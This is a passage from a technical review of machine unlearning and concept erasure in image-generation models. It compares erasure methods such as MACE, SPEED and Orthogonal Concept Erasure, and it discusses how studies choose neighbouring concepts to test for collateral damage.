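The order of removals can matter when each edit depends on the current model, whereas fixed changes add up to the same total in any order. In *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep the deletion requests and the unlearning procedure fixed, vary only the order, and measure how far each final model lies from a reference based on the retained data. Ten requests have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and a developer cannot in general find the best one by scoring each request separately, because the squared distance depends on interactions between pairs of requests.

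The problem becomes simpler if each update pulls the model back toward some stable state, shrinking the differences that earlier updates left. If each update multiplies those differences by a factor ρ below 1, the order of requests more than L steps back has an influence of roughly ρᴸ. At ρ = 0.5, five later removals reduce an early difference to about 3% of its original size. In tests on image classifiers, Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that with stronger shrinkage, the result depended on a shorter run of recent requests.

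The same shrinkage would limit how much the total deviation grows with the number of removals. If each removal adds a deviation of at most B and multiplies the existing deviations by ρ < 1, the total cannot exceed B / (1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9, the limit is 10B, even after a thousand removals. Without shrinkage, this limit does not apply. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) warns that small errors that hardly matter in one round can build up over several. This suggests checking whether a sequential method does anything to repair the model between removals.

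The order of the original training also affects unlearning. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) compares language models that learned the same material in different orders and then went through the same unlearning. Recently learned material was usually the hardest to remove. Models that forgot more slowly often kept more of their other abilities, so some of the apparent protection of those abilities came from less forgetting. A method can therefore meet the requirement in *ICCU* that the order of removal requests not affect the result, and still give different results on two models that learned the same data in different orders.

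### When similar tasks interfere more

In the linear memory, removal does more damage to concepts closer to the targets. Theories of continual learning conflict on how similarity affects forgetting, largely because their definitions of both terms differ.

Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, analyse linear regression with more parameters than training examples. They call two tasks similar if the weights that solve them best are close together. Forgetting is the rise in error on an old task since the model finished learning it. With two tasks, forgetting always grows with the gap between the best weights. Suppose there are half as many examples as parameters, no noise, and best weights of length 1. Their formula then becomes

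forgetting = −0.25 + 0.5 × (squared gap)

Identical tasks give −0.25, meaning that learning the second improves performance on the first. Unrelated tasks, with a squared gap of 2, give 0.75.

With four tasks, making the first two more alike can increase forgetting. In an example where the last two tasks share no features with the first two, the formula implies this whenever the number of examples per task exceeds about 38% of the number of parameters. This happens because forgetting is measured from the model's performance right after it learns a task. A similar first task helps the model learn the second, so its performance on the second starts higher and can fall further when it learns the third and fourth. A small neural network that classified handwritten digits showed the same patterns with two tasks and with four.

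That reversal should not appear in L(d, N), which always compares the edited model with the original. Lin and colleagues also calculate the final error averaged over all tasks. This average does not involve a starting point that changes, and it rises whenever any two tasks become less similar.

Other studies find that intermediate similarity is the most harmful. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, trained a "student" network to imitate two "teacher" networks in turn, and set the similarity through the angle between the teachers' input weights. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, kept the correct answers fixed and rotated a share α of the input dimensions for the second task. When the model has far more parameters than it needs, the worst-case forgetting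 is proportional to

α²(1 − α)²

The expression is zero when nothing rotates, because the tasks are identical, and when everything rotates, because the tasks no longer interfere. It is largest halfway between the two. When the model has only just enough parameters to fit the data, the expression becomes 2α, and the least similar tasks do the most harm. So the same pair of tasks can have the most harmful degree of similarity in one model but not in another.

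Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning*, explains much of the disagreement by separating two kinds of similarity. Let a be the correlation between the two tasks' input features, and b the correlation between the outputs that the tasks attach to those features. In a linear network, forgetting of the first task is

a²(a² − 2ab + 1)

where 0 means that the model keeps everything and 1 means that it does no better than before it learned the task. If the outputs match (b = 1), the formula reduces to a²(1 − a)², which has the same peak at intermediate similarity that Goldfarb and colleagues found. If the outputs are unrelated (b = 0), forgetting keeps rising with feature similarity, from 0.31 at a = 0.5 to 2 at a = 1, where the model is worse than if it had never learned the first task.

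Removing a target while keeping its neighbour resembles the second case. Macaws and toucans share many features, and the edit has to give one a new output while the other keeps its old one. This theory therefore predicts that the closest neighbours are damaged most, with no recovery at high similarity. Hiratani also found that this linear network can avoid the loss if training penalises changes to the weights in proportion to how much the first task depends on them.

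In *Formalizing Forgetting*, Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) extend the analysis to a broader class of models that see each training example only once. In their October 2026 results, a larger gap between two tasks' best weights never lowers the upper bound on forgetting. This does not show that less similar tasks always cause more forgetting, because actual forgetting can fall while its upper bound rises. They acknowledge that their bounds cannot capture the reversals that other researchers found.

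Their advice on task order depends on how much data each task has. Under one of their bounds, it is better to spread similar tasks out when there are enough examples. Lin and colleagues likewise found that alternating between two equal categories is best for sequences of four or six tasks. With fewer examples, the bound implies that similar tasks should be next to each other. A developer could not safely apply either rule to a list of removals without testing it.

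*Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (Li, Ding and Hu, May 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about similarity. The paper studies a model that meets several tasks in one long prompt, with no change to its weights, and states that similar later tasks increase forgetting. But it measures forgetting as the squared change in the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction gets worse. Its formula also doesn't support the claim. With two tasks and many examples of each, the change in the prediction is proportional to the difference between the tasks, so identical tasks cause almost no forgetting.

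Their experiment with a small language model also fits the formula better than the statement. Adding one news classification example after one sentiment classification example reduced accuracy on sentiment from 93.4% to 47.2%, although the two tasks have little in common. This result is a poor guide to removals that change a model's weights. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Graham, 2023) found no statistically significant effect of similarity alone.

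### From adding skills to removing them

Removals interfere with other abilities by the same mechanism as continual learning, because both change weights that those abilities use, but removals mostly lack the benefits of continual learning. Learning a second task can improve performance on a similar first one, which is why forgetting can be negative in Lin and colleagues' formula. Even when performance on the first task falls, the new ability may be worth the loss. A removal adds no new ability to offset the damage to toucans. Training on a retain set can restore some of the lost performance on neighbouring concepts, but this rehearses old material and would work without any removal.

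The two kinds of update also differ in when they stop. The regression theories assume that training on a task ends once the model fits it, but gradient ascent has no such stopping point. Mapping a target to an anchor is closer to ordinary learning, because the model learns a new response to "macaw" and training can stop once it gives that response. Continual-learning theory should therefore apply best to these removals.

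Continual learning also uses one measure of similarity where removal needs two. A task in a sequence disturbs earlier tasks and must then be protected from later ones, so its similarity to the others matters in both roles. In removal, the targets cause the disturbance and the neighbours must be protected. The targets' similarity to the neighbour and their similarity to one another can then have opposite effects. Suppose ten targets in the linear memory each have a cosine of 0.3 to the neighbour and are removed jointly with the same shift. The neighbour moves by 3.0 shifts if the targets are unrelated to one another, by 0.81 if their cosine to one another is 0.3, and by 0.47 if it is 0.6. Ten dissimilar targets would thus do more damage than ten near-copies of one target that are equally similar to the neighbour.

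## The view that better methods can prevent the damage

People who design erasure methods argue that if one method damages the concepts that should stay, and another erases the same targets while leaving those concepts almost intact, then shared representations did not make the first method's damage unavoidable. In *SPEED*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with UCE, the standard closed-form edit, and separately with their own method, SPEED. A face-recognition program identified 89.66% of the retained celebrities in the original model's pictures, 20.92% after UCE and 85.54% after SPEED. It still recognised the targets in none of the pictures after UCE and in 5.87% after SPEED.

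Li and colleagues attribute the damage to the compromise between erasing and preserving in UCE's objective. They argue that some error on the retained concepts always remains and that it accumulates as the list of targets grows. Their proof omits the case where the target embeddings are at right angles to all the retained ones, which makes the error zero. Real embeddings overlap, so the argument still holds in practice.

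### Fitting many removals together

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, traced the failures of earlier methods to three causes and designed a step for each.

The text encoder spreads a word's meaning over the rest of the prompt. MACE reports that the model still drew a puppy after the embedding of "puppy" was replaced with that of the marker that ends the prompt. The method therefore starts with a closed-form edit aimed at the surrounding words. In "a photo of an airplane", the edit gives the words around "airplane" the keys and values they would have if the prompt named the sky instead.

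Next, MACE trains one low-rank adapter per target. The original model generates eight pictures of the target, a segmentation program marks the area the target occupies in each, and 50 training steps weaken the attention between the target's words and that area. This training concentrates on the later part of denoising. The early part produces only a vague outline of a face, so changing it to remove Bill Clinton could also affect pictures of other people called Bill.

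Finally, MACE merges the adapters. The simple way is a weighted average, but MACE solves for the single matrix W* that minimises

Σᵢ ‖W*Eᵢ − (W′ + Δᵢ)Eᵢ‖² + λ‖W*R − WR‖²

W is the original matrix, W′ the matrix after the first step, Δᵢ the adapter for target i, Eᵢ the embeddings from that target's prompts, and R the embeddings to keep. The fit copies each adapter's effect only on its own target's prompts.

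With 100 celebrities erased, averaging the adapters cut recognition of the retained celebrities from 93.88% to 32.16%. The least-squares fit raised it to 61.78%, but recognition of the targets also rose, from 0.08% to 18.70%, so weaker erasure may explain part of the gain. Also concentrating on late denoising raised recognition of the retained celebrities to 84.56% and lowered recognition of the targets to 4.31%. Together, the two changes recovered 52 points of recognition for the retained celebrities, on the same model with the same targets.

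Averaging 100 adapters with equal weights reduces each one to a hundredth of its strength. The targets still disappeared, which suggests that the adapters mostly pushed in the same direction, as related targets do in a linear memory.

### Confining the edit to free directions

An edit Δ leaves a retained concept's output unchanged if multiplying Δ by its embedding r gives zero. SPEED makes this a strict requirement, where UCE only penalises violations. It works in three steps:

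1. Collect the retained embeddings in a matrix R and find every direction at right angles to all of them. These directions form the null space.
2. Build a projection P that keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the null space. For every retained embedding, Pr = 0.
3. Use ΔP as the edit, and choose the Δ that minimises ‖(W + ΔP)T − WA‖² + ‖ΔP‖², where T holds the targets and A their anchors.

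For any Δ, (W + ΔP)r = Wr. At this matrix, a null-space edit can therefore move a target's prompts while leaving in place any listed embedding that differs from the targets, whereas the κ bound assumes that an edit cannot move a target's prompts without also moving nearby ones. SPEED also holds fixed the embeddings of the empty prompt and of the marker that starts every prompt, because every image depends on them.

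Tu and colleagues use the same idea to protect a supertype. Their method, SuPLoRA, gives each group of similar targets a shared adapter, which is a product CB. B multiplies the word embedding, and C turns the result into a change in output. They find the main directions in the embeddings of descriptions of "bird", set B to five directions at right angles to these, and train only C. The adapter then has almost no effect on a prompt for "bird". It acts on what distinguishes macaws from birds in general, which may include the large beak they share with toucans.

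In Tu and colleagues' ablation, the choice of directions accounted for only part of the improvement. The CLIP score for supertypes was 25.19 with ordinary adapters, 26.08 when they froze B at random values, and 26.21 when they used the chosen directions, so most of the gain came from training fewer weights. For retained celebrities, accuracy rose from 79.12% to 81.12% and then 83.38% across the same three settings, and the chosen directions accounted for about half of the gain. They merge the groups' adapters with a least-squares fit like MACE's, which does not guarantee that the final edit stays at right angles to "bird". Grouping also helps little when a target, such as the fireboat or the parachute in their tests, has no relatives on the list. Accuracy on retained objects still fell as they added targets.

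### Counting the free directions

Exact protection of m independent concepts leaves 768 − m of the 768 dimensions in the model's word embeddings free for edits. If a target's embedding is a combination of protected ones, t = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + …, then every permitted edit ΔP gives ΔPt = 0, so none can change the target's output.

An edit can still move a target that lies partly outside the protected span, but it can use only the part outside. The table shows this for one target when all embeddings have length 1 and point in random directions. The last column gives the shift in a concept that is neither a target nor protected, as a fraction of the target's shift.

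| Protected concepts | Free directions | Relative size of edit | Typical shift in an unlisted concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 768 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 668 | 1.1 | 0.04 |
| 384 | 384 | 1.4 | 0.05 |
| 700 | 68 | 3.4 | 0.12 |
| 760 | 8 | 9.8 | 0.35 |
| 768 | 0 | impossible | none |

Protecting 100 concepts adds almost no damage here. Protecting 700 confines the edit to the few directions that remain, so it affects unlisted concepts more. Protecting a single concept close to the prohibited one can add as much damage as protecting hundreds of unrelated ones, because the edit must grow by the factor that Samanta and colleagues derived for separating two features.

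The targets use up directions too. For one matrix to remap N independent targets exactly while protecting m independent concepts, N + m must be at most 768. A hundred of each is well within that limit, but a thousand targets exceed it. If 768 independent targets all mapped exactly to "person", the matrix would turn every embedding into some multiple of the output for "person".

The count is only a rough guide to real prompts. A word's embedding changes with the words around it, so protecting "toucan" in every context may require several directions. Related concepts also share most of their directions, so a long list may span only a few strong directions and many weak ones.

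### What an approximate null space gives up

Li and colleagues' lists of concepts to protect include 1,352 fictional characters and 1,734 artistic styles. Either list could fill all 768 dimensions and leave no exact null space, so they treat a direction as free if the retained concepts have only small components along it. They compare the sum of the squares of those components, which is a singular value, with a cutoff. For characters and styles, the cutoff is 0.1, which allows a retained embedding to have a component of up to 0.32 in a direction treated as free. For celebrities, where the list has only 100 names, the cutoff is 0.0001, which allows a component of up to 0.01.

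With this cutoff, retained concepts are no longer guaranteed to stay unchanged. The error for a retained concept depends on the size of the edit multiplied by the component that the cutoff ignored, so a large edit can cause a visible change even when that component is small.

SPEED reduces the problem by protecting fewer concepts. It computes the erasure without protecting any concepts, measures how far each retained concept would move, and drops those that would move less than average. It then adds ten slightly altered copies of each remaining embedding and filters again. All the alterations lie along one direction, so the copies add at most one dimension. When Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh, the average FID for four other painters was 48.17 without the filter, 38.02 with it, and 29.35 with both the filter and the copies. Erasure became slightly stronger at each step, so the improvement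 did not come from erasing less. Loosening the filter to protect more concepts made both erasure and preservation worse.

### Rotating the weights

Sun and colleagues attribute the damage to adding anything to the weights, because addition changes both the lengths of a matrix's columns and the angles between them. In a small demonstration with the concept "cat", halving the weights hardly affected the picture. Rotating each column separately ruined the image quality, and rotating all the columns together changed what the picture showed. They conclude that the columns' directions determine meaning and the angles between them maintain image quality, although one concept is weak evidence for a general rule.

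Their method, Orthogonal Concept Erasure (May 2026), replaces W with QW, where QᵀQ = I. Such a Q can only rotate or reflect, so every length and angle stays the same. For a single target, it minimises

‖QWT − WA‖² + ‖QWR − WR‖²

With many targets, the separate mappings in the first term conflict. Sun and colleagues therefore treat the targets as a group. They turn the space spanned by the targets' outputs away from directions at right angles to the anchors' outputs. Each retained concept still has its own constraint. In both versions, a standard matrix factorisation gives the best Q directly.

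The dimension count also limits rotation. If the rotation Q fixes every retained output, it also fixes every linear combination of them, so it cannot move a target in their span. Rotation has less freedom than addition, because it cannot change the angle between the macaw's output and a fixed toucan output. In practice, the method lets retained outputs move slightly and balances that movement against erasure.

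The two groups also disagree about which matrices to edit. Sun and colleagues change only the keys, while Li and colleagues chose to change only the values after finding that editing the keys alone did little to remove Van Gogh's style.

### Erasing 100 celebrities

Both groups used the celebrity lists from *MACE*, with 100 people to erase and 100 to keep. They generated 500 images for each list from five prompts, such as "a portrait of" followed by the name, and counted how often the recognition program's top match was correct. The table gives these percentages, with the original model's scores in the first row.

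| Targets removed | SPEED: targets | SPEED: retained | Orthogonal: targets | Orthogonal: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2 | 89.7 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 89.1 | 0.6 | 96.9 |
| 50 | 3.5 | 88.5 | 2.7 | 95.9 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 85.5 | 3.4 | 94.4 |

After 100 removals, scores for retained celebrities had fallen by 4.1 points with SPEED and 3.1 with Orthogonal Concept Erasure. With 500 images, chance alone can shift a score by a point or more, so the losses after ten removals may be noise.

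The scores are not comparable across the two papers. In Sun and colleagues' test, UCE left 76.79% of retained celebrities recognisable, but also 58.67% of targets, which is very different from its results in Li and colleagues' test. When Sun and colleagues ran SPEED, it scored 92.67% on retained celebrities and 5.21% on targets, close to their own method. The evidence that both methods outperform UCE is therefore stronger than the evidence that one outperforms the other.

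The slow decline in the table also depends on retuning. Sun and colleagues lowered the weight on erasure from 1,500 for ten targets to 1,200 for fifty and 900 for a hundred. When they tried 1,200 with a hundred targets, accuracy on retained celebrities fell to 89.73%. Doubling the list at the same weight therefore raised the loss from 1.6 points to 7.8, while recognition of the targets was similar (2.7% and 2.0%). Lu and colleagues similarly retuned *MACE*, raising the weight on retained celebrities from 0.8 for one target to 20 for a hundred. Developers may reasonably tune a method for each list, but the resulting curve shows only the damage that remains after tuning, which can hide how quickly the conflict between targets and retained concepts grows.

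The prompts in these tests also name the erased celebrities, which is a weak test of erasure strength. When Li and colleagues used SPEED to erase nudity, an attack with full access to the model brought it back 75% of the time. Extra editing to resist attacks cut this to 45% but raised FID on general captions from 37.82 to 39.51.

### Concepts that nobody listed

The main objection to the engineers' case is that these methods protect the concepts developers list, and the tests mostly measure those same concepts. In the celebrity experiments with *MACE*, SPEED and Orthogonal Concept Erasure, the 100 people used to test preservation are the same 100 the developers listed for protection. Lu and colleagues show that a model can still generate Bill Murray after Bill Clinton is erased, but Murray was on the list of people to protect.

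In Sun and colleagues' experiments, each kind of protection mainly helped the material from which they had computed it. When they cut the weight on the listed celebrities from 3 to 1, recognition of those celebrities fell from 94.42% to 89.57%, though erasure also became slightly stronger. FID on captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, barely changed. When they instead removed the general protection, computed from COCO captions, recognition of the listed celebrities was almost unchanged at 94.32%, while FID worsened from 18.33 to 22.76.

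A null-space edit leaves unchanged both the concepts on its protected list and any unlisted concept whose embedding is a combination of theirs, so a varied list protects far more than its own entries. General protection computed from thousands of captions covers still more concepts. But it is an average, so rarely mentioned concepts have little weight, and it can also protect the concepts meant to be erased. Lu and colleagues had to drop it when erasing everyday objects, because the captions mention cats and airplanes.

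The reply is weakest for neighbours that resemble a target more than they resemble anything on the list. If the list protects toucans and hummingbirds, the edit for "macaw" acts on the features that macaws don't share with those birds. A parakeet that isn't on the list probably has many of the same features.

The protected list in Li and colleagues' celebrity experiment contains only celebrities, so their test on 1,000 COCO captions provides one check on unlisted material. FID between the pictures before and after the edit rose from 30.02 with ten targets to 39.23 with fifty and 44.97 with a hundred. The CLIP score fell only from 26.47 to 26.22, so the pictures changed more as the number of targets grew but still matched their captions about as well. Most of these captions have little to do with celebrities' faces. A closer test would protect fifty of the retained celebrities and measure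 the other fifty. If both halves kept their accuracy, the objection would be much weaker.

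## Choosing the nearby concepts to test

How much damage a study finds depends heavily on which concepts it tests. Wang and colleagues, who argue that damage is unavoidable, selected the candidate neighbours whose activations were closest to the target's. Li and colleagues, who argue that better methods can prevent it, tested 100 celebrities from their own protected list. Some of the disagreement would probably remain if both groups tested the same concepts, but nobody yet knows how much.

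Benchmarks differ just as widely. Suppose the target is "bear". *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) takes its concepts from the COCO photographs, where the other animals are the bird, cat, dog, horse, sheep, cow, elephant, zebra and giraffe. Amara and colleagues test the badger, beaver, panda and Tibetan mastiff, none of which is on the COCO list. *GrOCE* (Han, Ge and colleagues, 2025) removes a target along with its closest relatives, and its example for "bear" includes the panda among the concepts to remove. Losing the panda therefore counts as damage in the study by Amara and colleagues, is intended in *GrOCE*, and is not measured in *Side Effects*.

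Testers can find nearby concepts using a tree of categories, lists of related concepts, distances between text embeddings, or overlap between internal activations.

### Trees of categories

Saha and colleagues built a tree with 11 superclasses, such as "vehicle", at the top and 79 objects below them. Each object has variants below it that differ in size, colour and material. Each attribute takes one of three values or is absent, so every object has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and the whole set has 5,056 prompts. The target and everything below it in the tree form the erase set, and all other concepts form the preserve set.

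They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion v1.4 and used CLIP to classify the images. Accuracy on the erase set fell from 92.7% to between 23% and 34%, and accuracy on the preserve set fell from 92.2% to between 53% and 67%. Losses were greatest near the target. For example, after they erased "blue couch", none of the edited models they illustrate could draw a blue chair. But most of the preserve set is far from any one target, so an average loss of 25 points or more implies damage throughout the model. That is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that damage was mostly limited to neighbouring concepts. Prompts with several attributes may be harder for an edited model than plain nouns, which could explain the difference.

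Saha and colleagues also erased superclasses and then prompted for their members. For seven of the eleven superclasses, the members still appeared in more than 80% of images under all six methods. Erasing "vehicle" disabled the word itself but barely affected members such as cars and bicycles, which still appeared in 91.6% to 95.4% of images, compared with 95.7% in the unedited model.

Another of their tests puts the target and a second object in one prompt, such as "a blue couch and a potted plant". In the unedited model, the second object took on the target's attribute in 35% of images. After erasure, the rate was 17 to 26 percentage points higher. In one example, the model's attention to "wooden" moved from an erased bench to a bird, and the model drew a wooden bird. This attribute leakage affects any object that shares a prompt with the target, however far apart the two are in the tree,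 so tests with only one object per prompt will miss it.

Choosing test concepts from a tree can miss some that look like the target or share its name, because the tree may place them far from it. COCO puts the teddy bear under "indoor" with the toothbrush, far from the bear it resembles. WordNet, a large dictionary that arranges meanings in a hierarchy, gives separate places to "crane" the bird and "crane" the machine. But the prompt contains only the word, so an edit meant for the bird may also damage the machine.

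Coverage is also uneven. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, takes its categories from WordNet. Its standard list of 1,000 has about 120 breeds of dog but only one of horse, the sorrel, so a tester can find dozens of close relatives for a spaniel but hardly any for a sorrel. A shallow tree is almost useless for celebrities. Tu and colleagues place Aaron Paul and Doris Day together under "person", which makes every celebrity equally close to every other.

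### Lists of related concepts

EraseBench, the benchmark from Amara and colleagues, covers four types of relation between a target concept and its neighbours. A language model and ImageNet's hierarchy supplied candidates, and people removed the ones that image generators struggled to draw. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the neighbours lost, averaged over 8 to 15 targets for each relation. The Receler method adds small layers to the model and trains them against adversarial prompts.

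| Relation | Example | MACE | AdvUnlearn | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar appearance | cat and tiger | 18.6 | 20.7 | 19.6 |
| Similar artistic style | Monet and Pissarro | 19.8 | 41.6 | 46.2 |
| Same category | goldfish and guppy | 25.2 | 32.0 | 55.4 |
| Familiar pair | lock and key | 17.8 | 23.9 | 31.0 |

A tester who used only objects of similar appearance would conclude that the three methods do about the same damage. On neighbours from the same category, Receler does more than twice as much as MACE. (The benchmark calls this relation "subset-superset", but its examples, such as latte and espresso, are siblings.)

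Damage can be confined to concepts close to the erased one. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" with Receler, accuracy on "tiger" fell from 1.0 to 0.27 and on "lynx" from 0.94 to 0.12, while "house" and "hot air balloon" stayed at 1.0. Testing only "house" would have found no damage. But "cat" is an unusually bad case for Receler, whose average loss on similar-looking concepts was about 20 points. The damage also depends on the erasure method, as accuracy on "tiger" was 0.86 with MACE and 0.99 with AdvUnlearn.

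Lists can include relations that trees leave out. A tree of kinds records that locks and keys are both devices, but not that they appear together in pictures. Erasing "lock" reduced accuracy on "key" from 0.98 to 0.50 with MACE and to 0.30 with Receler. However, somebody has to think of each relation in a list and check it. EraseBench gives "violin" as a neighbour of "emerald", which is presumably a mistake.

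In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) used an image classifier to choose nearby concepts. They generated 500 pictures of each of five main concepts, such as "church", and counted how often other labels appeared among the classifier's top ten guesses for each picture. "Monastery" appeared for 445 of the 500 church pictures and "library" for 17. They chose four neighbours for each concept from the most frequent labels. This method finds visual similarities that a tree may miss, but only among the categories the classifier has labels for.

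When Bui and colleagues erased a concept, they mainly damaged concepts in its own group. The two exceptions were bell cote (a small structure that holds a church's bells) and oboe, which got worse whatever was erased, including Taylor Swift and Van Gogh. The original model drew each of them recognisably in only about 60 to 80% of images. EraseBench's screening would probably have removed concepts that the original model draws this unreliably, which makes its results cleaner but hides some of the most fragile abilities. It would be better to keep these concepts and report them separately.

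Bui and colleagues also found that erasing concept A can harm concept B more than erasing B harms A. Neither the number of steps between two concepts in a tree nor the angle between their embeddings can predict this asymmetry, because both are the same in either direction.

### Embeddings and activations

Comparing text embeddings takes little compute and works for any phrase, including celebrity names that no dictionary lists. Han and colleagues build a graph by linking words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above a threshold. They adjust the threshold to how much similarities vary in each region, so that crowded parts of the vocabulary don't merge into one cluster. A score then spreads from the target across at most two links, and the eight highest-scoring words join the target's cluster. They use the cluster for removal, but a tester could use the same procedure to choose nearby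 concepts. It can find words linked to the target only through another word, though the limit of eight is arbitrary.

A similarity score does not show why two concepts are close. They may be the same kind of thing, appear in the same captions or share a word, as "sea lion" and "lion" do. The word "crane" on its own has one embedding for both the bird and the machine. Concepts that look alike may also be far apart in a text embedding if captions rarely describe the resemblance.

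Activations are closer to where the damage occurs. Wang and colleagues' entanglement coefficient measures how much other concepts share a target's activation region. *OrthoEraser* (2026) tests the connection more directly by temporarily switching off the neurons that respond to the target and measuring which other activations shift. This could uncover neighbours that testers would not think to list. But it identifies neurons rather than concepts, so the tester still has to work out which pictures depend on them.

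Selecting neighbours by activation overlap also builds into the test one of the competing explanations, that shared representations cause the damage. If that explanation is right, these concepts should be damaged most, but a tester who measures only them cannot discover damage elsewhere. Activation overlap is therefore more useful for adding concepts to a test set than for defining the whole set.

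### Siblings in SELECT

Siblings are a natural place to look for damage because they share a category with the target without being examples of it. The 2026 revision of *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) defines a "sibling exclusive concept" as one that has the same parent as the target and core attributes that rule out its being the target. For "macaw", "toucan" qualifies but "parrot" does not, because macaws are parrots.

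Zhang and colleagues use these siblings mainly to guide the removal. A language model proposes candidates, and two scores then rank them.

1. The first score measures shared associations. For "blood", the associated words might include "red", "wound" and "stain". A second language model fills in blanks in sentences such as "A key visual cue of blood is ...", and the score compares how strongly the candidate and the target call up the same words. Candidates with the lowest scores go forward, since shared associations could bring the target back.
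2. The second score measures fit. It replaces the target with the candidate in ordinary prompts and checks, through perplexity, whether the sentences still read naturally.

The candidate that fits best becomes the anchor, and the next best go on the list of concepts to protect.

Their test of object erasure covers nine targets. For each, it includes the target, three to five synonyms or variants, three to five close neighbours and eight random concepts, with 200 images of each. Erasing "cat" reduced accuracy to 0% on the target and 7% on its synonyms, but only from 99.8% to 99.6% on the neighbours.

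The contrast with Receler's result on tigers could come from a better method, easier neighbours or both. A language model suggested both the siblings to protect and the neighbours to test, so the two lists could overlap. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same list of neighbours and leave some of them unprotected.

### Sampling a tree for a long list

With a concept tree, a tester can build a test set for a hundred targets without inventing neighbours for each one. For every target, the tester samples concepts at several distances from it in the tree. The table shows an example for "macaw", using a simple tree that divides animals into birds, mammals, fish and so on.

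| Relation | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | One step up | bird |
| Siblings | Same parent | toucan, hummingbird, black stork |
| Cousins | Same grandparent, different parent | tiger, goldfish |
| Distant concepts | Different main branch | church, trombone |

The tester must also fix the tree in advance. If someone inserted "parrot" between "bird" and "macaw", the toucan would no longer be a sibling of the macaw, and the measured damage to siblings would change even though the model had not.

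One parent and four concepts from each of the other three rows make 13 test concepts per target. With 100 targets and 100 images per concept, each edited model could require 130,000 images. Sharing test concepts among targets reduces this number considerably. If the targets fall into ten categories, the tester needs one parent and perhaps ten kept siblings per category, or 110 concepts and 11,000 images in total. One category's siblings can serve as another's cousins, but a few categories without targets must supply the distant concepts. For comparison, Saha and colleagues generated 20,224 images per model.

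The tester should also include what the tree leaves out, such as familiar pairs, lookalikes from other branches, other meanings of the same word, and prompts that combine a target with another object.

### When neighbours become targets

As the list of prohibited concepts grows, concepts that were neighbours become targets. In Tu and colleagues' experiment, nine of the 19 birds are targets. After the macaw alone is removed, 18 birds remain to test, but after all nine removals, ten remain. An average over "the surviving birds" therefore covers a different group as more birds are removed.

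This can distort the growth curve. In an invented example, three of the nine targets are parrots and none of the ten kept birds are. Removing any bird lowers the score of every non-parrot by 3 points, and removing one parrot lowers the score of each remaining parrot by 30 points. The developer removes the three parrots first.

| Birds removed | Birds left | Average loss, all birds left | Average loss, the ten kept birds |
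|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 10 | 27 | 27 |

The ten kept birds lose exactly 3 points with each removal. The average loss over all surviving birds rises only from 6 to 9 points when the number of removals triples, because the two worst-affected birds become targets and drop out of the average. This makes the damage appear to saturate. If the developer removed the least affected birds first, averaging over all surviving birds would make damage appear to grow faster than it does.

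Zhang and colleagues met a related problem when they moved from erasing single objects to erasing celebrities. A celebrity's sibling concepts may also be on the list to erase, so protecting them would conflict with erasing them. The researchers instead protected a predefined set of 100 celebrities. With MACE, choosing a separate anchor for each target made erasure slightly stronger than anchoring everyone to "a person", but recognition of retained celebrities was lower, at 76.9% compared with 79.0%. They suggest that anchors acting on overlapping neighbourhoods without local protection may have contributed to the lower recognition.

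The remedy is to choose the test concepts before removing any targets. A tester would take the longest planned list of targets, pick concepts from the same categories that are not on it, and measure those same concepts at every N. Some of them should be left out of the concepts the method is set to protect.

Results should also state how many of each test concept's siblings the developer has erased. After Tu and colleagues' 30 object removals, the toucan has nine erased siblings, while a kept relative of the parachute may have only one. An average over all kept objects hides this difference. Testing the toucan after the nine bird removals alone, and again after all 30, would show how much the other 21 add to the damage. If developers erase an entire category, it has no siblings left to test, and the report should state this rather than average over only the categories that still have some.

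### Damage or intended result

Even with a fixed test set, someone must decide which related concepts each removal should also erase. If a car still appears after "vehicle" is removed, Saha and colleagues count that as a failure. A developer who wanted to disable only the general word would count the same image as successful preservation. Tu and colleagues deal with the reverse case, where the model must lose specific birds but keep the general category.

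It is also hard to decide which concepts count as synonyms. Bui and colleagues treat "Welsh springer spaniel" as a synonym of "English springer" but "Clumber spaniel" as a neighbour, although the classifier's top prediction for pictures of Welsh springers was "English springer" only 2.5% of the time. Amara and colleagues expect removing "bear" to remove polar bears too, but want it to leave pandas intact, although pandas are also bears.

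These labels can change the result more than the choice of method does. After Amara and colleagues erased "cat" with AdvUnlearn, accuracy fell by 20 points on "lynx", 1 on "tiger" and 7 on "panther", an average of about 9. They expect "kitten", "tabby" and "British shorthair" to disappear too, and accuracy on those fell by 13, 80 and 53 points. If all six were meant to stay, the same images would give an average damage of 29 points.

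The purpose of the removal should determine which nearby concepts are erased and which are kept. An actor who asks a developer to remove their likeness presumably also wants prompts with their nicknames and best-known roles to stop producing it, but has no claim over other people with a similar face. A developer who removes a dangerous pathogen probably wants its strains removed too. Whoever makes the request should mark each test concept as "erase", "keep" or "disputed" before the edit, and the tester should report results for the disputed concepts separately.

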